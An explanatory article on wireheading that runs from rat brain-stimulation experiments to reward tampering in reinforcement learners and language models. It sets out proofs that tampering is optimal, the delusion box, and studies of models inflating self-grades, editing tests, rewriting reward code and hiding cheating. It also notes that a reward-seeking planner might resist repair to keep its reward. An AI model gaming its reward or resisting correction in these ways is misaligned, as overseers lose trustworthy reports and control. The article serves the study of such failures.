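# Wireheading and the design of drives that satiate

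## Reward, drives and self-stimulation

Wireheading means raising a reward signal by interfering with whatever produces it, instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage. The word comes from science fiction about people with electrodes in their brains, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed it for learning machines. A program that learns by maximising a number may get the highest value by changing the number directly.

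A drive is a standing source of motivation, such as hunger or curiosity. Animals have many drives and can satisfy most of them for a while. For example, a rat stops eating when it has had enough. Designers of artificial agents often take a reading for each drive, multiply it by a fixed weight and add the results into a single reward. Some writers blame wireheading on this weighted sum and propose drives that satiate, meaning that they stop motivating the agent once it has met the need. Judging this proposal requires some knowledge of how artificial agents learn from reward, and of what happened when experimenters gave animals a switch that triggered their own reward.

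In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards are often given less weight. If the successive rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the discounted return is G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 at the first step, 9 at the second and 8.1 at the third. The reward channel consists of the agent's sensors, the code that turns their readings into a reward and the memory that stores the result. Training depends only on the channel's output, so if a sensor fault raises the reward, the policy shifts just as it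 would for good work.

### The rat at the lever

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, discovered the effect by accident in late 1953. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints his account. Olds had aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain, but it missed and landed in a nerve pathway of the forebrain. He gave the rat's brain a mild shock whenever it walked into one corner of a large box, and the rat kept going back to that corner. By giving a shock each time the rat stepped in a chosen direction, Olds could soon steer it to almost any spot in the box.

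Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then let the rats stimulate themselves. In their experiment, published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), pressing a lever closed a circuit and sent current through the electrode. The lever worked for three hours and was then switched off for half an hour, according to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an account of the method by science writers at NeuWrite West. The experimenters measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever at least once.

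The effect of stimulation depended on where the electrode was. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of school revision notes, gives the figures for all 15 rats. Four had electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. They responded in 75–92% of intervals while the lever delivered current and in 6–21% after it was switched off. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, further back in the brain, never responded with the current on but responded in 21–31% of intervals with it off, which suggests that the shock there was unpleasant. The samples were small, with only one rat at five of the nine sites.

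Olds (1958) reviewed a much larger body of tests in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Without current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in the way of the box's only opening, and at most about five times an hour after that. With current, rates ranged from about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain to about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and reached 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. Each press delivered at most half a second of stimulation, so a rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more.

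Olds tested whether pressing at such a rate was merely a compulsion, set off by the shock and kept going by the small box, by putting the pedal at the far end of a maze. The rats' time on the first run of each day, before they had received any stimulation, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. They had learned where the pedal was and went to it. In another apparatus, the rat got three shocks to the brain at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at the other. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful foot shocks to reach brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to reach food.

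Some hungry animals chose brain stimulation over food. In an early test, Olds withheld food from a rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms and stimulation halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there, without reaching the mash. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how the offer of stimulation affected hungry rats' pressing for food. When experimenters offered food and stimulation together for a limited time each day, some rats took the stimulation to the point of starvation. Time spent pressing for stimulation left them less time to eat, and they could not catch up afterwards. People often leave out this time limit and describe the rats as starving beside a full bowl.

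### Whether the animals ever had enough

Olds found that brain stimulation satiates at some sites, although it is often said never to. In a 48-hour test, one rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day. Olds took this for genuine satiation. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a later review from the University of Michigan, similarly distinguishes a hypothalamic "focus", where the appetite often seemed relatively insatiable, from a surrounding field where the animals usually reached a definite stopping point.

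Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that both delivered stimulation. Each press of one lever also raised the current slightly, and each press of the other lowered it. Over sessions of four and six hours, the rats switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow bounds. So a rat that keeps pressing for hours may still prefer a certain current to a stronger one, though two animals are weak evidence for a general rule.

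Hunger and hormones also affected how much rats stimulated themselves. At some sites a hungry rat pressed faster than a full one, within a limited range of currents. At one site in the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain, a castrated rat pressed when it had received testosterone and ignored the lever when the hormone ran low. Across 16 animals, those that pressed more when hungry tended to press less when given testosterone, and vice versa. Olds inferred that the reward system divides into parts that serve different drives. He also saw the results as evidence against the common view among psychologists that reward is only the reduction of a drive, since the stimulation added input to the brain and still rewarded the animal. At some sites the same current even made rats eat more. The drive-reduction idea survives in AI as homeostatic reward, which rewards an agent for moving closer to its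 set points.

*Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (Bursten and Delgado, 1958) extended the work to monkeys, and doctors who had implanted electrodes for treatment saw a similar effect in people. The Michigan review describes the patients' own reports as "not extensive", but they include extreme euphoria from some placements, and relief of pain and a feeling of well-being from others. In 1972 a patient known as B-19, treated by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, protested when the staff took his stimulator away and pleaded for a few more presses. A 1986 case report describes a patient with a stimulator at home who spent whole days using it, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current. Single cases like these show that self-stimulation can take over a person's life, but not how often it would,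 or whether humans have some sites that satiate and others that do not.

A high rate of pressing also does not prove pleasure, though the comparison with machines depends only on the behaviour. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review of research on "wanting" and "liking", reports that L-DOPA, a drug that produces surges of dopamine in the brain, does not raise people's ratings of their pleasure. Dopamine surges tracked how much people wanted more of a drug but indicated little about how much they liked it. This evidence concerns drugs, not electrodes, but it is a reason to be wary of the phrase "pleasure centre".

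### From electrodes to robots

Larry Niven, an American science-fiction writer, coined "wirehead" in stories that mention the rat experiments. His wireheads are people with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centres, and they usually die because they neglect everything else. His novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) is about one such death.

Writers on AI also use "wireheading" for cases that involve no brain stimulation. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) applies it to any faking of reward signals, whether by a drug user or by a program that rewrites its own code to report the highest possible reward whatever happens. He also describes a light-seeking robot that ends up permanently pressed against a light bulb. He calls this accidental wireheading in one place and distinguishes it from the active kind in another, but the robot's sensor is working and the light is real. A narrower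 definition is useful here, and a second robot helps to illustrate it.

Suppose a house robot has two drives, one to keep its battery charged and one to keep the rooms tidy. A gauge gives the reading B, the battery's charge as a percentage. A camera and an image-recognition program give the reading T, the percentage of rooms that are tidy. The robot's designers compute its reward from B and T.

The robot is wireheading if it raises its reward by interfering with the reward channel, for example by overwriting the true value of T in its memory with 100 while the rooms stay as they were. The technical name for this is reward tampering. The robot may change either the reward function, such as by replacing the designers' calculation with a line of code that always returns the maximum, or the function's inputs, such as by taping a photograph of a tidy room over the camera.

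Reward hacking includes tampering and every other unintended way of scoring well. A robot that sweeps everything off the floor and into a wardrobe has hacked its reward without tampering with the channel. The camera, the code and the memory all work as designed, and T really is 100 by the designers' measure, but the measure is a poor one. Tomasik's light-seeking robot is another example of hacking without tampering, if its makers wanted anything more from it than sitting in the light. A better definition of tidiness would address the wardrobe problem, but it would not stop the robot from using the photograph. Preventing that kind of tampering calls for sealing the camera and the memory.

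### Three suspected causes

Why would the house robot wirehead at all? Discussions of the subject tend to run three explanations together.

Wireheading depends on access to the reward signal. A robot can reach its own camera, code or memory, but a rat in the wild has no lever connected to its reward neurons. Olds's rats had one because he built it. An agent that maximises return may have good reason to use such access, and for some agents there is a proof that controlling the signal is the best policy available.

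Another possible explanation is that the drives are combined in a weighted sum. Suppose the designers set the reward to w₁B + w₂T, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. A high enough score on one drive makes up for a shortfall on the other, so one corrupted reading can offset the neglect of everything else. The hungry rat that stopped short of the mash looks like a case of this. But the experiment does not show that a rat's brain adds its drives together, and the results with hunger and testosterone point to systems that are at least partly separate. An agent with a single drive also has nothing to add up and may still gain by seizing its signal, so the sum cannot be the whole explanation.

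The last is the lack of a bound, a level at which the agent has had enough. Tomasik argues, without testing it, that reinforcement learners will tend to wirehead unless they have diminishing returns, boredom or something similar, because otherwise an agent may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion. Capping the reading at each step is not enough. B and T both stop at 100, but a robot that collects the maximum at one step still gains by collecting it again at the next. Olds similarly limited each shock to half a second, but the rats with hypothalamic electrodes kept pressing for as long as they physically could. The septal rat comes closer to having a set point, the level at which a drive is satisfied. It had the same access to its own reward, but when the lever was available all day, it pressed about one twenty-fourth as often per hour.

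## Checking whether an agent gains by controlling its reward

The designer of a drive system should first ask whether the agent can change a reading without changing what the reading measures. If it can, the designer needs to know whether doing so yields more reward than doing the task. The house robot can tape a photograph of a tidy room over its camera, which sets T to 100 and leaves the house as it was. If people keep making a mess, so that even a robot that tidies constantly holds T at only about 80, the photograph yields more reward than tidying.

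*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) turns this check into a short proof that, under stated conditions, tampering is the best action for a reward-maximising agent.

### When tampering is the best policy

The proof separates the state of the world from the observation, which is whatever the agent's sensors report. The designers care about the state, but the reward depends only on the observation. A task action can change the observation only by changing the state. For example, the robot picks up a sock, the room becomes tidier and T rises. A tampering action changes the observation directly. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the proof rests on three assumptions:

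- Manipulation: the tampering action always brings the maximum reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Task limit: no task action has an expected reward above some limit L, and L is less than 1.
- Availability: the agent can take the tampering action in every state.

An agent that tampers at every step gets a total discounted reward of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because the reward at each step is at most 1. If the agent takes one task action first and then acts optimally, it gets at most L at the first step and at most γ/(1 − γ) from the later steps. Tampering immediately gives 1 + γ/(1 − γ), which is better by at least 1 − L. Since L is below 1, the agent loses reward whenever it delays tampering to work on the task.

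With L = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always tampers gets 10. An agent that works for one step and tampers after that gets at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, and one that never tampers gets at most 8. The gap between 10 and 9.8 is 1 − L, which doesn't depend on the discount factor. Even an agent that cares only about its next reward (γ = 0) prefers the 1 it gets from tampering to the 0.8 it could get from working. So making an agent short-sighted doesn't keep it from tampering if it can tamper immediately.

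Short-sightedness does help when tampering takes preparation. Suppose the robot needs n steps to find a photograph and reach the camera, and gets no reward in the meantime. Tampering is then worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 8.1 for two steps of preparation, slightly more than the 8 from honest work, but only 7.29 for three. With γ = 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, tampering would be worth more than honest work even after 22 steps of preparation.

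*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) simulates an agent that searches a grid for a reward dispenser and plans six steps ahead. One tile modifies the agent so that it always perceives the maximum reward afterwards. The agent searches for the dispenser normally until this tile comes within its six-step horizon, then goes straight to the tile. After that it does nothing useful, because every action yields the same reward.

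We can sort defences against tampering by the assumption they try to make false. Sealing the camera and the memory targets availability, the assumption that the agent is able to tamper. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers.

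Other defences target the manipulation assumption by reducing the reward for tampering. If the designers add a second sensor that detects a covered camera and deducts 0.3, the photograph yields a reward of 0.7, which is less than the 0.8 for tidying. Some designs remove the incentive to tamper, for instance by having the agent use its current reward function to evaluate any change to that function.

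The proof requires the task limit L to be below 1, so it fails if a drive that satiates lets honest work bring the full reward of 1. But the photograph and the tidy room then bring equal reward, and the robot may settle on whichever is easier to learn. Everitt and colleagues note a related exception, that an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. Such a function also gives the agent no reason to do any work, so the designer of a satiating drive needs a reward that reaches its maximum when the need is met and stays below it otherwise.

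The proof is about the best policy, which training doesn't always find. A trained agent may never try the tampering action, or may not be pursuing reward at all. But the proof does show that, where its assumptions hold, better optimisation of the reward leads towards tampering and away from the task.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) had already compared how agents with different aims behave when they can rewrite their own inputs. These agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment a computer program could produce and takes the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an ideal planner would do.

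The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also sends the box a program, which can alter the observation before the agent receives it. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box.

The reinforcement-learning agent gains by controlling its reward. It programs the box to replace the reward in each observation with 1. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone gives at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, assuming the agent would get the full reward if there were no box. Using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 0.67 for an agent that averages a reward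 of 0.5, and about 0.83 for one that averages 0.8. These are upper limits, so the agent may use the box at a lower P.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box. It gets credit once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and it gets more credit for reaching it sooner. The box can produce those observations faster than real work can. This case counts against the idea that a bound prevents wireheading, because the agent gains by faking success even though its total utility can never exceed 1 and its goal has a definite stopping point.

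The prediction-seeking agent gets credit for each observation it predicts correctly. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to show it something predictable.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has reason to leave the box alone. It gains by ruling out possible descriptions of its environment, and it learns nothing about the outside world by watching the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best version of this agent will not consistently use the box.

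This exception is not secure. Ring and Orseau offer most of their results as "arguments", not proofs, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the arguments about the other three agents as incomplete. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives two conditions for the knowledge-seeking agent: the box must be unable to generate random observations, and the agent must be unable to predict the real environment. The first condition matters in practice. Aslanides put a tile that emits random observations next to the starting position of several knowledge-seeking agents. Two that valued unpredictable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third, which valued changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise and explored normally. Ring and Orseau's agent chooses actions that make its inputs as unpredictable as possible, so noise could probably stop it from exploring too.

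Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can overwrite. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and only losing the program that keeps it there could reduce it. The agent overwrites only the reward part of its observations, so it can still see threats coming. Unlike the rats that neglected food for brain stimulation, an ideal planner would keep itself running in order to keep its reward, and might resist anyone who tried to repair it.

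A designer can also use the delusion box as a test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a delusion box is easy to attach to any reinforcement-learning environment, but suggests that a better test would make the box a natural part of the environment, for example by letting an agent in a physics simulation alter the light around it and so distort what it sees.

### Tracing how an action reaches the reward

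The proof and the delusion box both assume a known way to tamper, but in practice the designer has to look for one. Everitt and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions could affect its reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else, such as the state of the rooms. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first may affect the second. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

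For the house robot, the intended route is:

action → state of the rooms → camera image → reward

A robot that can write to its own memory has another route:

action → reward function → reward

And a robot that can reach its camera has a third:

action → how the camera relates to the rooms → camera image → reward

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can cause it and doing so raises its reward. Changing the reward function can be such a goal only if the function lies on a path of arrows in the diagram from a decision to a reward. Such a path does not prove that the incentive exists, because one item on it may have no effect on the next. The designer still has to calculate whether the agent can raise its reward by changing the function.

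Ruling out an incentive also depends on drawing the diagram correctly. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of ordinary moves. The game's designers would probably not have drawn an arrow from the controller to the code that keeps the score, but an agent playing the game could in principle use the bug to set its score directly.

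The two unwanted routes correspond to the two kinds of reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues illustrate both in a small grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area multiplied by one setting, plus the number of rocks there multiplied by another, and each setting is either +1 or −1. The settings start out wrong and reward rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a particular tile.

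An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set the rewards for diamonds and rocks both to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended function gives 1 − 2 = −1 and the altered one gives 1 + 2 = 3. This is tampering with the reward function. Avoiding the user to keep a faulty function in place would also be tampering, even if the agent touched no code, because the designers were relying on the user's correction.

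In another version, the reward function is fixed, but its only input is the agent's view of four tiles of the grid. The reward is the number of diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile, like sticking a small picture to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four positions with fakes and walking to the goal area, where the reward function works as written but on false input.

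Everitt and colleagues count a change to the input as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the world and the input outside the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes its camera image, but this isn't tampering because the designers expected it. An observer can't tell whether an agent has tampered from its states, actions and rewards alone. They also need to know which part of the environment the designers regard as the reward function and what the designers assumed about it.

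The diagrams also help in choosing sensors. If the robot uses the same camera to find its way around and to measure tidiness, covering the lens leaves it blind, which gives it some reason to keep the lens clear. If a separate camera measures tidiness, the robot can cover that camera and still find its way around, so the incentive to tamper is stronger. A designer who adds a dedicated reward sensor therefore needs to protect it better than a shared one.

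### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested their prediction in a setting where tampering takes a single step. The model writes an answer and then gives itself a grade between 0 and 1. If the grade is also the reward, the model can get the maximum by giving itself a 1, whatever it wrote. All three assumptions of the proof hold as long as honest grades would be below 1.

The experiments used two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored each summary by comparing its wording with that of a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

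The experiment compared three conditions. In the control condition, the model gave no grade and its reward was its true score on the task. In the honest condition, the model graded itself, but its reward was still the true score. In the self-grade condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from tying the reward to the grade, not from self-assessment itself.

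On summarisation, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward. So the models overrated their summaries even when their grades did not affect the reward, and linking the two increased the inflation by about 0.37.

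Some of the 0.55 may come from the scoring method. A good summary that uses different words from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, so even a fair grade could look inflated. The comparison between the conditions is more reliable, because the same measure applies to both.

Inflation in the self-grade condition was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. In the honest condition it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward is more attractive when honest work on an ambiguous task is likely to score badly. This fits their proof that the gain from tampering is at least 1 − L, and so tends to be larger on tasks where the model does poorly.

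Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting think that capable models may treat tampering and the task as two sources of reward to be added together. But correct answers earned nothing in this condition, so the model may just have kept an ability it already had, which is a simpler explanation. The low scores on summaries also don't show that the model weighed good work against tampering and chose tampering, because only the grade earned it anything.

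The experiment is good evidence that, at least in a simple case, training will teach a model to inflate a grade it controls when that grade determines its reward. It is weaker evidence about complicated tampering or larger models. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might inflate them more subtly. They also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since it could still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

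Similar failures occur when the model never states a grade. Some researchers train models without an answer key by having the model answer each question many times and rewarding the answers that match the majority. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this improved performance at first, but then the reward suddenly rose and accuracy on new questions collapsed. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earned full reward because the reward measured only whether the model's answers agreed with each other.

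*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards drawn from a model's own confidence eventually lead to collapse, whatever the training settings. The failure varies with the reward. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer, for example, produces very short answers, because each extra word lowers the probability. The time to collapse also varies. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable on mathematics problems under majority voting, but collapsed after about 200 steps when its reward was its own certainty. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, reports that collapse under majority voting appears only when training uses many problems, so a short trial on a few problems could miss it.

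There is less evidence of language models altering actual reward code. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases in the new environments, and the series of tasks was artificial, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behavior.

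Agents seem to find loopholes much more easily when they don't have to tamper with the reward channel. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of grid-world safety tests into text for language models. Even before training on the tests, the models scored well on the reward they could see and poorly on hidden safety objectives. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap, because the models settled on strategies that earned reward early and never discovered the safer ones.

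Early rewards can also lead an agent away from solving a task even when solving it is the better policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents whose reward came from a satiating signal with a proven cap on its return. Solving the task was the best policy at every setting checked, but agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved.

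## Judging whether a trained system pursues its reward

An agent can have an incentive to tamper with its reward but no inclination to do so, so the designers of the house robot also need to find out what it pursues after training. If it pursues tidy rooms, it will leave the camera alone even when a photograph is within reach. If it pursues a high reading, the designers have to rely on locks and penalties.

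*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The robot would qualify if it preferred a messy house with a photograph covering its camera lens to a tidy house with a dead camera, even if it had no explicit notion of reward. Turner argued that training is unlikely to produce agents like this.

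### What reward does during training

Turner points out that reward arrives after the agent acts, and the training algorithm then strengthens the computations that led to it. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the ordinary word makes it sound like something the agent must want. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot is processing information about trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens its tendency to spot trash and pick it up. Later the robot may work out that pressing the button itself would also trigger an update. But none of its past decisions depended on getting the button pressed, so training has given it no preference for that.

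Training also can't reinforce a shortcut that the agent never takes. Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in the light of the rewards it earns. In the simplest case, the agent makes one choice from a fixed list, and training adjusts a preference score for each option. The expected change in an option's score is then proportional to

p × (R − A),

where p is the probability that the agent picks the option, R is the reward for it and A is the agent's average reward. Suppose the photograph brings a reward of 1 and the robot averages 0.8. If the robot tries the photograph one time in ten, the product is 0.02. If it tries it one time in a million, the product is 0.0000002, and there is only about a 1% chance that it will try it at all in 10,000 episodes.

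Some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to reach the best policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of each situation's value and passes the value of a rewarding situation back, step by step, to every situation that can lead to it. Turner points out that such an algorithm could send a person across the world to take cocaine. He argues that the guarantees don't carry over to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI, the theoretical planner in the delusion-box argument, would wirehead, but he doesn't think real training leads towards anything like AIXI.

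One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that try to maximise it. Selection for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward. If the robot gets its reward exactly when the rooms are tidy, a robot that pursues tidiness does as well in training as one that pursues reward. This answers the objection, but because the two robots score equally, training gives no reason to expect the one that pursues tidiness either. Turner also argues that an agent that already cares about trash has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the agent into one that no longer puts trash away.

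Turner allows for exceptions. If the robot hits the button by accident early in training, the algorithm will reinforce pressing it, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what that would do. The language models that graded their own work had no such protection, because every answer they gave included a grade. Turner also considers an agent that trains on many tasks. Solving mazes earns reward only in mazes, and writing sonnets only when someone wants a sonnet, but working out what will earn reward could help with both.

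That second exception matters for language models, which train on many kinds of tasks. They also learn about reward, graders and AI training from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can reinforce. In 2022 Turner noted that he had not analysed this case. He has since become less sceptical about reward-seeking in language models, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one that puts the reward signal first.

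### Planning agents and their desires

Turner's claim covers methods that don't require the agent to plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that an agent designed to predict the reward from each plan and follow the best one is also generally not trying to maximise its reward, even though it looks like a stronger candidate for wireheading.

The agent Byrnes describes learns a model of the world from experience and learns to predict how much reward different situations bring. It can't look up the true reward function and only observes rewards as they arrive. Its plans therefore depend on learned estimates attached to concepts in its model, such as "tidy room" or "stubbed toe", which Byrnes calls desires. He pictures the learning rule as a demon that edits these desires. If the agent gives a scenario 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to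 be −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts whatever the agent had in mind at the time. The agent and the demon together form a reward-maximising system, while the agent on its own pursues whatever the demon has made desirable.

The reward signal could become one of those things once the agent has a concept of it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if nothing else is at stake, from a strong one, which leaves the agent caring about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have the weak kind and almost none have the strong kind, though he doubts that human pleasure is quite the same as the brain's reward signal.

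He gives three factors that affect whether the drive appears. The first is timing. If the learning rule mainly credits whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives slightly too late to get the credit. The second is a possible bias towards simple predictors, such as a direct sensory reading, over abstract ones. The third, which he calls "finders keepers", favours whichever concept predicted the reward first. Suppose tidying brings the robot a reward of 0.8, and each experience halves the gap between predicted and actual reward. After five experiences the gap is 0.025. If the robot only then learns that a number in its memory predicts the same reward, almost no unexplained reward is left to make that number desirable.

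This account also implies that a planning agent would still wirehead under some conditions. If a photograph falls over the lens, the robot gets a reward of 1 when it expected 0.8, and the learning rule makes the photograph more desirable. New tasks keep producing unexpected rewards, and "a high score" may be the only concept that predicts reward in all of them, so the agent may come to desire a high score. An agent that understood reward before it understood its tasks might desire reward from the start. And if the designers give the planner an accurate model of what tampering does and have it rank plans by the resulting reward, it will tamper once it plans far enough ahead, as Aslanides's grid agent did. Byrnes himself says only that a robot with a reward button might or might not want to grab it.

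An agent may interfere with its reward channel for reasons other than wanting reward. Byrnes expects an agent that understands the demon to try to sabotage it by default, because the demon could erase the agent's current desires. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's similar remark that an AI might take control of the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values. A designer who sees a robot tampering with its reward code would need to check whether the reward went up.

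### Three readings of a model that cheats

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to fix a bug, and the model edits the tests so that the broken code passes. This may be a habit that earned reward in training and that similar requests now trigger. The model may instead be pursuing a high score, in which case it works out what the grader (the automated process that marks its work) checks and supplies that. Or it may be pursuing the reward itself, and would change the stored number just as readily. Turner's argument concerns only pursuit of the reward itself, so a model that learns to cheat doesn't refute it.

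The three readings predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If the grader stops rewarding passed tests, a model acting out of habit keeps editing the tests until further training stops it. A model that pursues a high score looks for whatever the grader rewards now. A model that pursues the reward signal itself would take any route to it, even after the grader had failed its work.

Habit is enough to explain most of what Çağatan and Zhao found in their text-based grid worlds. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. Before training, the small models scored poorly, with no gap between the visible reward and the hidden safety score. After reinforcement learning, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over a single arrow. Their visible reward settled at about 22 and their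 hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned a visible reward of up to about 50, so even an agent that cared only about reward would have done better by completing them. The models never tried a full lap, so they didn't discover the better policy, just as a lack of exploration keeps Turner's robot away from the button.

Another game in the set, Tomato Watering, does allow tampering. The agent is supposed to water plants but can use a bucket that makes every plant appear watered. Without training on the game, GPT-5-mini got an average visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, which suggests that it sometimes used the bucket. But the highest possible visible reward was about 55, and the prompt did not describe the rewards, so this is weak evidence that the model was pursuing reward. Good scores can also mislead. One model appeared to accept shutdown, which is the safe behaviour,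 because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

More capable models cheat in more varied ways. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test environment, obtained solutions it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. The cheating also made the model's ability hard to measure. METR's estimate of the length of task it could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the cheating attempts were counted.

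An evaluation of this kind doesn't train the model, so a model seeking reward would have no reason to cheat unless it mistook the evaluation for training. A wish for high scores explains the varied tricks and attempts at concealment more easily than one fixed habit does. But a model that had learned many separate habits from many coding tasks might behave the same way.

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in coding environments of the kind Anthropic uses in production. Models that learned to hack their reward there also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, though general misbehaviour is not the same as pursuing reward. The misbehaviour spread less when the training prompt presented the hack as acceptable, even though the hack earned the same reward. This fits Turner's view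 that a reward's effect depends on what the model was computing when it earned it.

### Testing for a wish for high scores

Researchers can test whether a model acts from habit or from a wish for high scores by changing what it believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, used this method. The researchers could not simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

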